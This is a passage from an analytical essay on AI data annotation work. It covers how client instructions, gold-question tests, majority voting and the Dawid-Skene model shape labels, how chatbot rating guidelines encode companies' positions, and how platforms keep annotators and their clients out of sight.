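Miceli and colleagues explain this lack of argument with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that other people accept as legitimate and natural. Bourdieu calls such meanings arbitrary because they reflect somebody's interests and could have been different. The researchers found that annotators regarded most categories as self-evident, as Ali did with the faces. Annotators also took for granted the client's right to decide, which is why the team in Buenos Aires tried to guess the client's wishes even when it was free to choose.

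The idea of symbolic power helps explain how a client can get its way without threatening anyone, but it fits almost any evidence. Annotators would call a category obvious whether a powerful client had led them to see it that way or it really was obvious. We don't need the theory to explain why people agree on what a bus is. It is more useful for the faces, because we have independent reasons to doubt that anyone can reliably tell a Korean from a Japanese person in a snapshot.

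It also doesn't fit Gonzalo or the workers who objected to the racial categories, since they saw the client's view as foreign and applied it anyway. For these cases, Miceli and Posada use Michel Foucault's term "dispositif", which means an arrangement of texts, practices and objects that shapes what people do and what they accept as true. In data work, the texts are mainly the instructions. The practices include briefings, reviews and the habit of deferring to clients, which economic dependence reinforces. The objects include drop-down menus and accuracy scores. A worker who disagrees with the racial categories finds no other option in the menu, risks a lower accuracy score if she gives an unexpected answer, and can't afford to lose the account.

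Rewriting a document to invite workers' opinions would achieve little if the software still had nowhere to type them. But Miceli and Posada go further and claim that the arrangement couldn't function if any one of its elements were missing. The petrol station project from Miceli's own fieldwork is a counterexample, because the annotators organised the data around what they imagined the client wanted even though it had predefined no answers.

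Smart and colleagues add another of Bourdieu's terms, habitus, for the durable habits of perception people acquire from their place in society. Annotators from different countries bring different habits to the same picture, while the categories mostly come from rich Western countries. Smart and colleagues also point out that social categories change as people adopt or reject them. A dataset doesn't change with them, so a model may keep sorting people by categories they have abandoned.

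### Experiments on instructions

Neither field study measured how many labels would have differed under other instructions. Miceli and Posada recruited platform workers through Facebook and Discord groups where people discuss difficult tasks, so strange instructions may be overrepresented among those the workers shared. The documents prove that such rules exist, and the interviews illustrate how workers deal with them. But 210 documents gathered this way can't show how common flawed categories are, and neither study traced one into a finished product.

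Experiments provide better evidence that instructions change the data. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 collections of questions for testing language software. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions that contained about eight examples on average. The researchers identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples, then searched for it in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7 per cent of the examples and 60.5 per cent of the workers' questions. In five collections, it was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples.

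To test whether "how long" is just the natural way to ask about duration, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks. The students used "how long" in 38 per cent of their duration questions without examples and 68 per cent with them. For the other task, the share of questions asking for a name rose from 8 to 32 per cent with examples. The natural wording therefore accounts for some of the pattern but not all. The trial was very small, and graduate students aren't typical crowdworkers. But they had no account to lose, which suggests that examples can steer people without any economic pressure.

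Parmar and colleagues then trained small models using only the questions that followed the pattern. Across seven collections, the average score was 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. On one collection about numbers, the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained that model on all the questions, so the lower score came from too little training on questions without the pattern, not from those questions being harder.

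On the six collections where the researchers tested both a smaller and a larger model, the smaller one scored about 16 per cent lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger one about 8 per cent lower. Both models are tiny compared with today's chatbots, so these percentages probably don't apply to current systems. But a test in which most questions have the same form is narrow regardless of the model's size.

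Those crowdworkers were writing questions, which leaves more room for imitation than choosing a label does. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an experiment that randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task labeling hate speech and offensive language. The proportion of texts they labeled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, as did the performance and predictions of models trained on each set of labels. Because the assignment was random, differences between the annotators are unlikely to explain these results. If the design of a task can change the labels this much, the definition of hate speech probably affects them too.

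### Conventions, errors and harm

Clients still need to give instructions. If half the annotators label SUVs as cars and the other half label them as trucks, a model can't learn where the boundary is. The annotators in Sofia and Buenos Aires found clear instructions helpful, and preferred simple tools and short lists of categories. Miceli and colleagues object to standards that serve only profit, but don't consider standardisation harmful in itself.

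People who write their own categories also have to standardise. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news reports about the killing of women and revised the list of good and bad reporting practices. The project involved 79 people from 35 countries. Participants found it hard to agree on one list and disagreed, for example, about whether a report should give the exact location of the crime. The organisers' English phrase "passionate outburst", an example of sensational language, became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a term with a long history of excusing such murders. Gao and colleagues later held separate workshops in Spanish and English, and describe their aim as a "tactical consensus". These difficulties came from trying to use one list in many places, not from the demands of a distant client.

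Showing that somebody chose a category is therefore not enough, because somebody always does. Many choices are conventions, and another choice would have worked equally well if everyone had followed it. Counting SUVs as cars is a convention. Using "pedestrian lying down" for somebody sitting on the ground is probably one too. The label is odd English, but the software may only need to detect that a person is low down in the road.

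The earlier version of that rule, by contrast, was an error by the client's own standards, because it left out people whom the car had to avoid. Labeling a man "African American" when he is Brazilian is also an error, however consistently workers do it. Asking annotators to identify a stranger's ethnicity from a photograph is a less obvious mistake. The photograph doesn't contain that information, but annotators will always supply an answer, and they may even agree on one if they share a stereotype.

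Harm depends more on how the client uses the labels. Accurate ethnic labels could help a government pick out members of a minority in a crowd, or help a developer discover that its software fails more often on dark-skinned faces. The annotators in Sofia couldn't have known which use they were contributing to.

Sometimes a category is both wrong and harmful. On Workerhub, Miceli and Posada found an image of cartoon figures in Jewish skullcaps inside an oven, with another character watching. The client wanted workers to label images as racist or not, and told them not to count this kind of image as racist. A filter trained on those labels would let antisemitic pictures through. The need for consistent labels doesn't justify the rule, since the opposite rule would have been just as easy to follow.

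Clients have a commercial reason to correct some of these problems but not others. A maker of self-driving cars will want to know that its labels omit people asleep on the ground. A company that sells only in the United States gains nothing by adding a category for caste, and may not mind if its racial categories offend the Venezuelans who apply them. Even when clients read workers' reports, they are therefore more likely to correct the problems that affect their business.

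### Guidelines for judging chatbots

Workers who rate chatbots also follow instruction documents. CBS News reports that developers write detailed manuals of their preferred ethical positions, which human reviewers or AI systems use to judge a chatbot's answers. Raters have little other guidance on questions such as how a chatbot ought to discuss religion.

Safety guidelines from Surge AI, one of the large data companies, show how fine the distinctions can be. Under a version that was public in July 2025, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people wanting to push a "gay agenda", but should answer a request for a good joke about gay people if the joke isn't insulting, because the user might want harmless humour. Both rules are defensible, but to apply them to a new request, a rater has to imagine who is asking and why, and this will vary from rater to rater.

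At xAI, the guidelines reflected openly political aims. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* (February 2025) drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. xAI told its annotators, whom it calls "tutors", to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in the chatbot's answers. Sample prompts included the question of whether it is possible to be racist against white people. The company had fixed the answers to some questions in advance, in one case as "a hard yes", and it marked sample responses as good or as violations of its principles.

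According to CBS News, the tutors also learned that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but that it should avoid claiming both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Neither rule is unreasonable, but following both requires somebody to decide when both sides have merit. A tutor who disagreed with xAI about a debate would be in Gonzalo's position, whatever her politics.

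Apple's guidelines are a more disputed case. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises a Politico investigation that compared the 2024 guidelines for Apple's AI with a version from March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. About 200 people in Barcelona used the guidelines to evaluate the AI's answers for Transperfect, an Apple subcontractor. MobileSyrup (2025) reports that the new version treated diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as controversial and dropped a definition of intolerance. Apple and Transperfect both denied any change of policy. AppleInsider argued that companies update such guidelines all the time and that Politico had read a political motive into routine edits.

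The documents show how quickly a client can change the standard for rating answers. A rater in Barcelona could have given the same answer a different mark in April than in February because the instructions had changed, even if her own views had not. The documents don't establish why Apple made the changes. They also don't show how much the changes affected its products, because ratings are only one of several influences on a model.

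These documents still matter when AI does the labelling, because developers can give them to a model too. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compared models given a minimal task description with models given the full guidelines written for human annotators. The full guidelines substantially improved the labels on every dataset and with every model.

*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) points to a difference between training people and instructing models. New annotators usually need training because the guidelines don't convey everything their writers meant. Ali could fill the gaps by walking around the office and answering questions. For a model, somebody has to write those explanations down, which could make the client's assumptions easier to inspect if the client publishes the text. But a model might not ask which label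 to use for a man asleep on a bench, as an annotator might have, unless the client tells it to report cases that the categories don't cover.

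## How quality control turns disagreement into error

Since clients seldom have true answers to check labels against, they compare workers' labels with other people's. A worker's accuracy score may show how often she agreed with the client on a few test items, with a reviewer on her finished work, or with the other workers who saw the same items. On any of these measures, someone who misread an item gets the same mark as someone who understood it and disagreed.

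### Questions with a known answer

Many clients start by screening workers on their record. For one labelling task on MTurk, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) accepted only people with at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97 per cent or more. Applicants may then have to pass a qualification test.

On the platform run by Appen, a data company, the test consists of gold questions, which are items with an answer set in advance. Appen's *Quality Management* explains that the software compares the worker's answer with the client's and lowers her accuracy score if they differ. The client sets a minimum score for passing the entry quiz, and Appen applies the same minimum throughout the job, mixing more gold questions in with the paid items. If her score drops below the minimum, she loses access to the job, and Appen replaces her answers with someone else's in the finished data.

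Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 gold questions per job. They should look like the other items, so that workers don't take special care over them. Clients should write a reason for each answer. Workers see the reason when they get a question wrong, so the questions train people as well as test them. The client can accept more than one answer on matters of degree, such as how positive a tweet is. If too many workers miss the questions and contest them, the software pauses the job and prompts the client to review them.

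These rules allow for the client being wrong, but the client decides whether to accept a second answer, and one dissenting worker can't pause a job. Scoring can also be harsher than it looks, because one wrong part makes a whole multi-part gold question wrong. A worker who matches the client on 95 per cent of the parts would be marked right on a five-part question only about 77 per cent of the time, if her disagreements are independent.

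Gold questions work only if the client knows the correct answer to each, or the few acceptable ones. This is safer to assume when nobody is likely to dispute the answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which had workers sort people's remarks about Covid-19 vaccination by theme, took its four test questions from remarks that earlier annotators had labelled with very high agreement. Such questions catch workers who aren't reading, but they reveal little about how someone will judge a difficult remark.

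### Reviewers and daily counts

Outsourcing companies rely more on reviewers. *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two annotation centres in India, where one of its authors spent 160 hours observing in the summer of 2022. Whenever a quality checker changed an annotator's answer, the team logged the original as the annotator's error, which assumes the checker is always right.

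The centres turned these errors into accuracy rates, which they combined with speed and a "goodwill" score to rate each annotator from 1 to 4. Goodwill included how compliant people were, whether they supported their teammates and how often they asked for time off.

Annotators also had to meet hourly targets. One team leader told them that they could go to lunch only if they had completed 25 items an hour. Teams worked out such targets in trial runs, but clients had to approve them. On a mapping project, the trial suggested 50 items an hour, but the client wanted 60 to 70. A senior manager objected that people can't keep up the pace of a single trial hour when they repeat the same task all day.

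On another project, an annotator called Teju had to decide whether two online listings were for the same product. Neither she nor the colleagues she asked could tell whether one of the listings was for a film or a video game. One colleague, Ram, told her to skip it, because if their accuracy dropped, they would be called to a meeting and lectured. Skipping protects an annotator's score, but it removes difficult items from the data, which are often the most useful for training a model.

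The tracking sheets also credited each answer to one person, although annotators often worked together. Annotators who checked bills for a shop without tills once had to follow an adult and three children who kept picking up items that were then put back. Three or four annotators divided the family between them and agreed on the final bill. The system could not record that they had shared the task.

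Chandhiramowuli and colleagues visited only two centres, both affiliated with a company that had agreed to the research, and didn't measure how many items annotators skipped. Their observations are good evidence that accuracy targets change how people work, but they can't show how much the targets change the data.

### Agreement and majority vote

If several workers label the same items, the client can score them without supplying any answers. The simplest score is the share of items on which two workers agree. Since people sometimes agree by luck, researchers usually correct for chance:

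(A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the observed agreement and C the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), argue that a high agreement score doesn't guarantee good labels, since workers can share a mistake, and that accurate work can still score badly. This can happen when one category is much more common than the other. If two workers each judge 90 per cent of posts correctly and make their errors independently, they will agree on 82 per cent of the posts. When half the posts are hateful, their score, corrected for chance agreement, is 0.64. When only 5 per cent are hateful, it falls to 0.25, although the workers are just as accurate.

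Clients usually combine several workers' labels into one by majority vote. This works well when there is a right answer, each worker is more likely than not to find it, and their errors are independent. Under these conditions, five workers who are each right 80 per cent of the time will produce a correct majority about 94 per cent of the time. But if groups of people interpret an item differently, the result depends mainly on how many members of each group are voting.

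### How a test can decide a vote

An invented example shows how gold questions and majority votes can combine. Applicants for a hate speech task are split equally between group A, who agree with the client on 90 per cent of the gold questions, and group B, who agree on 70 per cent. All of them are careful and honest, and they must match the client's answer on 8 out of 10 gold questions to pass.

About 93 per cent of group A pass the test, but only 38 per cent of group B. Group B therefore shrinks from 50 per cent of the applicants to about 29 per cent of the workers. Five randomly chosen workers then label a post that everyone in group A reads one way and everyone in group B reads the other. Group B's reading wins the vote about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the test.

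A longer test makes the imbalance worse because it measures agreement with the client more accurately, so fewer members of group B pass by luck. With 50 questions and the same pass mark of 80 per cent, about 99 per cent of group A and 8 per cent of group B pass. Group B then makes up about 7 per cent of the workforce and wins fewer than one vote in 200. Gold questions hidden among the paid items have a similar effect, since workers have to keep answering them.

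The calculation would be the same if group B were careless, and the test would then be working as intended. The client can't tell from the pass rates alone whether group B is careless or reads the posts differently. It could largely avoid the problem by testing people only on posts that both groups read the same way. Both groups would then pass at the same rate, and people who weren't reading the posts would still fail.

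### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority voting gives every worker's answer the same weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method that weights answers by how reliable each person seems to be. Dawid and Skene were working on patient records in which the true answer was unknown, including five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

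The model supposes that each item has one true label, which nobody can see. It also gives each worker an error table, which lists how likely she is to give each answer for each possible true label. A program can estimate both in turns:

1. It starts with provisional labels, for instance from a majority vote.
2. It compares each worker's answers with the provisional labels and fills in her error table.
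3. It uses the error tables to recalculate how likely each label is for each item, then returns to step 2 until the numbers settle.

Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a page in the data company's software documentation, describes a ready-made version of this procedure.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × θ₃(k, y₃) × …

Here π(k) is the share of all items whose true label is k, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the chance that worker 1 answers y₁ when the true label is k.

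Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with two labels, where 20 per cent of items belong to label 1 and 80 per cent to label 2. Two workers choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2. If the true label is 1, the chances of their three answers are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If it is 2, they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The two products are

0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

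so label 2 has a probability of about 89 per cent, although it lost the vote. Label 2 is the more common label, which explains part of this, but it would still have a probability of 66 per cent if both labels were equally common. The third worker rarely chooses label 2 when the true label is 1, so that answer carries more weight than the other two combined.

If a worker gives the same mix of answers whatever the item is, her answers don't affect the model's result. A worker who consistently leans towards one label can still be useful, because the model corrects for the bias. Passonneau and Carpenter collected judgements from up to 25 crowdworkers on which dictionary meaning a word had in a sentence. For most sentences the model assigned one meaning with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. The data cost less than half as much as data collected the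 conventional way.

That certainty depends on the assumption that each sentence has one true meaning. The model also treats workers' errors as independent once the true label is fixed. People who share a dialect or a political outlook may give the same answer for the same reason, but the model counts their answers as separate evidence. In the invented example, group A makes up 71 per cent of the workers who passed the quiz. A program that starts from the majority vote would probably treat group A's reading as true and record group B's as error. It would then give group B's answers less weight on other posts, which could leave the group with even less influence than in a simple vote.

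The same difficulty arises in medicine. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, used a model of this kind on chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Walter and Irwig estimated that one reader had a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent, against about 1 per cent for the others, and missed 36 per cent of cases, against about 24 and 25 per cent.

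That reader may have been less accurate, or may have used different criteria. Walter and Irwig add that the figures would also fit if the other two tended to make the same mistakes. With three readers, the model has seven unknown quantities and seven independent counts to estimate them from, so no data are left to test its assumptions. A fourth reader would have allowed such a test.

### What a low score costs

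*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions, or 49.2 per cent, after manual review. On MTurk, clients didn't have to pay for rejected work, and each rejection lowered the worker's approval rate. A worker with four rejections in her first 100 tasks has a rate of 96 per cent, too low for a job that requires 97. She needs 34 approvals in a row to qualify.

A platform can also take work away without banning anyone. *Minority Reports* (2025), a paper on getting good labels at a lower cost, notes that a task-assignment system may remove nearly all of a consistently low-scoring worker's tasks. To the worker, this could look like an ordinary shortage of work.

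Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who blamed all low agreement on worker error. When many workers disagreed, these managers rejected their answers and refused to pay them. Such widespread disagreement more often means that the instructions are unclear or the items lack enough information, and withholding pay fixes neither problem.

Like Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech in Venezuela, workers can protect themselves by giving the answer they think the client expects. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 research papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025, reports that the threat of non-payment leads workers in the global South to suppress their own views and guess "what the requester wants". Two of the three studies it cites for this are the one by Miceli and Posada and the interviews with Indian annotators by Wang and colleagues, so the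 review adds less independent evidence than its size suggests.

Even so, this guessing makes agreement scores harder to interpret. If every worker tries to predict the client's answer, their agreement will rise without the labels getting any closer to what the workers themselves think, so a high score may mean only that the client is predictable.

Munir and colleagues also argue that majority voting silences minorities on subjects such as toxic language, and that its results typically reflect a Western, white and male perspective. They cite a system that lets developers choose which kinds of annotator sit on a "jury". Changing the jury altered 14 per cent of decisions about whether comments were toxic, so for most comments the choice of jury made no difference. But the share varies with the material. The review cites research on conflict zones in which annotators disagreed about hate speech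 in up to 71 per cent of cases.

The review goes too far when it treats ground truth in general as an illusion. Its best examples concern toxicity, safety and identity, where people's experience affects their judgement. They don't show that a task like counting the buses in a video has no right answer.

### Why clients filter workers

Fraud is common enough that clients need some protection. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight MTurk workers labelled each Reddit submission as for Brexit, against it or neither. The researchers had expected agreement of about 0.80, but it was 0.746 and 0.710 in the first two batches of 1,000. They inspected the answers and found that several of the busiest workers weren't reading the text. Some answered at random, and others used a fixed pattern to get through more tasks.

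All of these workers had approval rates of at least 98 per cent. The paper suggests that many clients approve bad work because they fear workers will review them badly on other websites. If so, approval rates can shut out an honest worker because of one strict client and keep a dishonest one in business because several others are lenient.

The researchers then calculated how often each worker matched the majority of the other seven. They removed the workers with low scores and had the submissions labelled again, after which agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. The increase alone doesn't prove that they removed the right people, because agreement rises whenever dissenters leave. The inspection is better evidence, because most submissions took neither side and an unusual opinion about Brexit would not easily explain a random spread of answers across three categories.

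In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, too, the main reasons for rejection were obvious copying and the lack of a meaningful explanation. Because the researchers had asked workers to explain each answer briefly, they had some basis for telling carelessness from disagreement, which labels alone would not have given them.

Clients also need consistency for reasons unrelated to fraud. A car's software has to treat a person in the road as an obstacle every time. A moderation system must either show a post or remove it, and users can reasonably complain if it removes only one of two identical posts. But developers can meet this need without discarding workers' disagreements, as long as they set a rule for what the product does.

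### Keeping the disagreement

Soft labels preserve disagreement by recording how the workers' votes were divided. If three out of five workers call a post hateful, its soft label is 0.6, while a majority vote would record "hateful". A model trained on soft labels can estimate what share of workers would call a new post hateful. Its developers could remove everything above 0.3 from a children's app and everything above 0.8 from a forum for adults. A majority vote fixes the threshold at one half before anyone knows where the model will be used.

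Soft labels can include only the judgements of workers who were admitted to the task. In the invented example, half the applicants held group B's reading, but it would get an average share of 29 per cent on a post that divides the groups. Clients who want to keep disagreement therefore also have to look at their entry tests.

The evidence on whether soft labels produce better models is mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most on the implicit cases, and majority voting tended to label these as containing no enthymeme. The model trained on majority labels found 60.8 per cent of the implicit cases, while the model trained on soft labels found 70.6 per cent. The two models also had different training objectives, so the soft labels may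 not account for the whole gain.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found less benefit in a study of sexism in several Arabic dialects. Training models on soft labels or individual annotators' labels changed their overall agreement with the annotators less than it changed which comments they agreed on. Models trained on soft labels were also poor at recognising which comments people would disagree about, scoring only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than a simple method based on word frequencies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking large language models to predict the vote or imitate individual annotators did not consistently improve their agreement with the annotators, compared with asking for a single label.

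Other researchers try to predict each annotator's answers separately. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested several such methods in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), using a large collection of datasets with ratings on ordered scales. The methods generally worked better for annotators who tended to agree with others. This is understandable, because a model can learn about a typical annotator from everyone who resembles her, but it makes the methods weakest for the people whose views a majority vote would lose.

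Modelling groups of annotators is a compromise. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts annotators by how often they agree with one another and models each group, partly because a separate model for every person can be impractically expensive. A group also provides more labels to learn from than one person does. But people who agree may share a culture, or they may only have misunderstood the instructions in the same way, and it is impossible to tell which from their labels alone.

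Measuring progress fairly is also hard. If the labels used to test a model come from a majority vote, correctly predicting a minority's reading counts as an error. Developers have to decide whose answers the model should match before they can say whether it has improved.

### Error, ambiguity or a difference in values

Harvey and colleagues propose treating annotation as measurement. An annotation team would first define what it wants to measure, then design the task to measure it. It would check whether the results are reliable (repeated measurements give the same answer) and valid (they capture the intended concept). Agreement between workers is evidence of reliability but not of validity. The proposal draws on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers in North America. Harvey and colleagues haven't tested whether it produces better models.

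Its most useful part is a list of reasons labels go wrong, since each reason calls for a different response. The table adapts four of these reasons, with examples from data work.

| Source of disagreement | Example | A sign of it | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's error | Someone loses count of the vehicles in a video | She gives a different answer on a second viewing | Give feedback or more training; drop the answers if it continues |
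| Unclear instructions | The list doesn't say whether an SUV is a car | The disagreement ends when the client adds a rule | Rewrite the instructions and have the items labelled again |
| Too little information | A snapshot doesn't reveal a person's ethnicity | Workers choose "can't tell" if they have that option | Find better data or leave the item out |
| Different values | People disagree about whether a joke is hateful | They understand the rule and still disagree | Keep all the labels, or state whose standard applies |

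Harvey and colleagues add the annotator's identity as a fifth source. If a worker pastes in a chatbot's answer, even a sensible one, it is useless to a client who wants to know what people prefer.

Asking the same worker again after some time can help separate these cases. If her answers change, she was probably guessing or tired, but if they stay the same, she may have a settled view. Hardly anyone makes this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported it. The check requires paying for the same label twice, and nobody has established how long to wait before asking again. A worker who has misunderstood the instructions may also give the same wrong answer both times, so the client would still need to ask for her reasons.

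Most tasks mix several kinds of disagreement. A hate speech project will have some careless workers and some who sincerely disagree, so it makes sense to sort disagreements item by item. Clients could use undisputed items to catch workers who aren't reading, and avoid using disputed ones to decide who gets paid.

Harvey and colleagues suggest addressing differences in values with clearer instructions and better categories. These would make labels more consistent, but mainly by telling workers to apply the client's values instead of their own. That is sometimes necessary, because a moderation system needs one policy on hateful jokes even if the public will never agree on one. A written policy still has an advantage over a majority vote among people who passed the client's test, because others can read the policy and object to it, while the result of the vote looks like a fact about the joke.

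## How the work is kept out of sight

Once a majority vote has settled a label, the finished dataset does not show that anybody disagreed, and it seldom shows who did the labelling. Sociologists call work like this invisible labour. *Mechanisms of invisibility* (2017) traces the term to the mid-1980s, when the sociologist Arlene Kaplan Daniels wrote of the "invisible work" that women did without pay, such as housework and volunteering. Scholars have since applied it to many kinds of work, paid and unpaid.

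Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argued that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People infer work from indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed situation, and these indicators vary with the setting. Talking About Organizations, a podcast about management research, identifies three cases in the article. An observer may see the product but not the worker, as when guests admire a clean house and ignore the maid. The observer may also see the worker but not the product, or see neither.

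Calling data work invisible means little without saying to whom, because some people see more of it than others. An engineer who receives a file of labels from a platform sees the labels but not the workers who made them. A chatbot's user sees neither, while a team leader in Antananarivo sees both.

### Who can't see it

Uber passengers can't tell whether a person has just compared two photographs of their driver, and ChatGPT users can't tell whether a person will later read their conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked internal documents, that people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information. An early ChatGPT FAQ page did warn that AI trainers might review conversations, but users could easily miss it.

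The client's engineers know that people do the work, but often know little about them. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, studied 52 people who ordered data work on platforms such as MTurk, and found that these clients often had naive ideas of who their workers were. This ignorance can also harm the data. Annotators know best how the labels came about, yet clients often leave them out of discussions about the dataset.

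Governments also know little about data workers. Krystal Kauffman, who worked on MTurk from 2015 and later became an organiser and researcher, complains in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that American policymakers have no consistent understanding of who data workers are, what they do or how much they add to the economy. Part of the reason is that platforms class most of their workers as independent contractors. The nature of the work doesn't require that classification. *Turkopticon*, a 2013 paper on MTurk by Irani and Silberman, describes a 1985 American case about people who looked up telephone numbers at home for a fixed sum each. Their employer called them contractors, but the courts decided that they were employees with a right to the minimum wage.

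*Mechanisms of invisibility* lists three things that hide work: law, culture and place. Culture hides annotation when a chief executive dismisses it as "a low-value task", and place hides it when people do it in their kitchens or on another continent.

Managers and platforms can monitor data workers constantly, even when the people who use the results don't know who those workers are. Of the 67 people who told Pidoux and colleagues where they worked, 37 worked only on their employer's premises. The researchers think supervisors can watch workers there much as they would in a factory. Platforms record each worker's speed and accuracy.

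### Workers who don't know what they are building

In *Done Data Work*, Kauffman (2026) describes labelling satellite and aerial pictures on MTurk for a client called GeoHIVE. Kauffman had studied geology and was delighted when the work appeared. It involved searching the pictures for nesting cranes, whales and, in the Galápagos, tortoises. Several years later the instructions changed, and workers had to mark border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a desert. A set of 10 to 15 pictures paid between 25 and 65 cents. The client didn't tell workers the location or the purpose.

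Kauffman stopped after a few sets and looked into the client. GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar, a satellite company with contracts from the US Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. Kauffman suspects that the labels helped the authorities catch migrants, but accepts that the project may have been harmless. There was no way to find out because the client did not say what the labels were for.

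Figure Eight, a data labelling platform, did work for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage with Google's help. A Figure Eight account executive told The Intercept (2019) that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military. Clients could choose to show their names, he said, but "most of the time, it's kept anonymous".

On the Toloka platform, reporters could see who had commissioned each task. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) found tasks there that included drawing boxes around bodies in a security-camera picture of a girls' dance class. Two of the clients were NTechLab and Tevian, Russian companies that make facial recognition software. Without the clients' names, the reporters might have found the tasks unsettling but would have learned little from them. Toloka's example shows that a platform can name its clients, and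 suggests why some clients would prefer to stay anonymous.

The evidence about Appen is less direct. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reports that Appen tells its workers little about what their tasks are for and has held $17 million in US military contracts. According to Tech Policy Press, Appen also supplied a secret military unit called Big Safari. The contracts show that Appen worked for the military, but not which workers did the tasks. The Pulitzer Center article's summary says only that people in places targeted by US forces "may have been" working for them unwittingly, which is closer to what the contracts can prove than the headline is.

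### How software hides a person

An application programming interface, or API, is a list of instructions that one program accepts from another. For example, a programmer can send a photograph to another program with an instruction to shrink it and get a smaller one back. Gray and Suri explain that MTurk's API worked in nearly the same way, except that it let a program pay people to do the task.

The client's software sent MTurk a picture, a question, a price and the qualifications a worker needed. MTurk listed the task, a worker answered it, and the software received the answer as data. The software could compare it with other workers' answers and approve or reject it without anyone at the client reading it. Someone else at the client who used the software later might never learn that a person did one of its steps.

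Amazon promoted MTurk's resemblance to ordinary computing. It advertised the service as "human intelligence through an API", and its founder, Jeff Bezos, introduced it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006 as "human-as-a-service". The phrase plays on "software-as-a-service", in which customers use a program over the internet and needn't care which machine runs it or who maintains the machine.

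Irani and Silberman argue that hiding workers helps clients think of themselves as inventors and forget that they are also employers. One large client, Dahn Tamir, told them that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid. The head of a crowdsourcing start-up treated complaints as information about his software. If many workers disputed the rejection of their work, his team would consider changing the rule for judging answers, but it rarely reversed past decisions. Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010) had warned that programmers too often treat paid workers as just an API call.

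Irani formally interviewed only four clients, though she talked to many more, so these remarks illustrate an attitude but don't show how common it is. Using an API doesn't require this attitude. A client could still answer complaints, but would have to pay somebody to read them.

### Confidentiality agreements, code names and job titles

When Pidoux and colleagues asked about problems at work, 42 of the 63 people who answered named strict confidentiality agreements. More had probably signed one, since this figure counts only those who saw the agreements as a problem. Tech Policy Press reports that platform workers often have to sign such an agreement when they accept a task, and are not allowed to talk about the work elsewhere. A worker who is unsure what the agreement covers may keep quiet about her pay as well as the client's data. That makes it hard for her to find out whether others are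 also working unpaid hours.

Confidentiality agreements restrict what workers may repeat, and code names also limit how much they know about the work. Job listings on these platforms very commonly leave out any information about the final client and give only a nickname or a short description of the project. For example, nobody could tell from the name "Project Lily" that the job involves reading strangers' conversations with ChatGPT.

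Job titles can also hide the work from outsiders. Pidoux and colleagues found that contracts may describe people as "customer service representatives" even though they annotate data and moderate content as well as serve customers. A labour inspector or statistician who relied on such titles would place these people in the wrong industry.

Other job titles make small tasks sound grander. Arends and Cleary analysed thousands of job advertisements from Mindrift, a subsidiary of Toloka, and describe its work as micro-tasks "sugar-coated as AI training or tutoring". An account of the investigation from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes Joan Kinyua, a worker, who said that annotators with doctorates "get paid like everybody else". The titles are sometimes accurate, since an expert who writes a rubric does help to train a model. Figure Eight called its workers "contributors",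 a word that could equally describe volunteers.

The reporters concluded that the opacity was "by design". They may be right, but vague advertisements alone don't prove it, because a platform that recruits before it has signed up clients would also have little to tell applicants.

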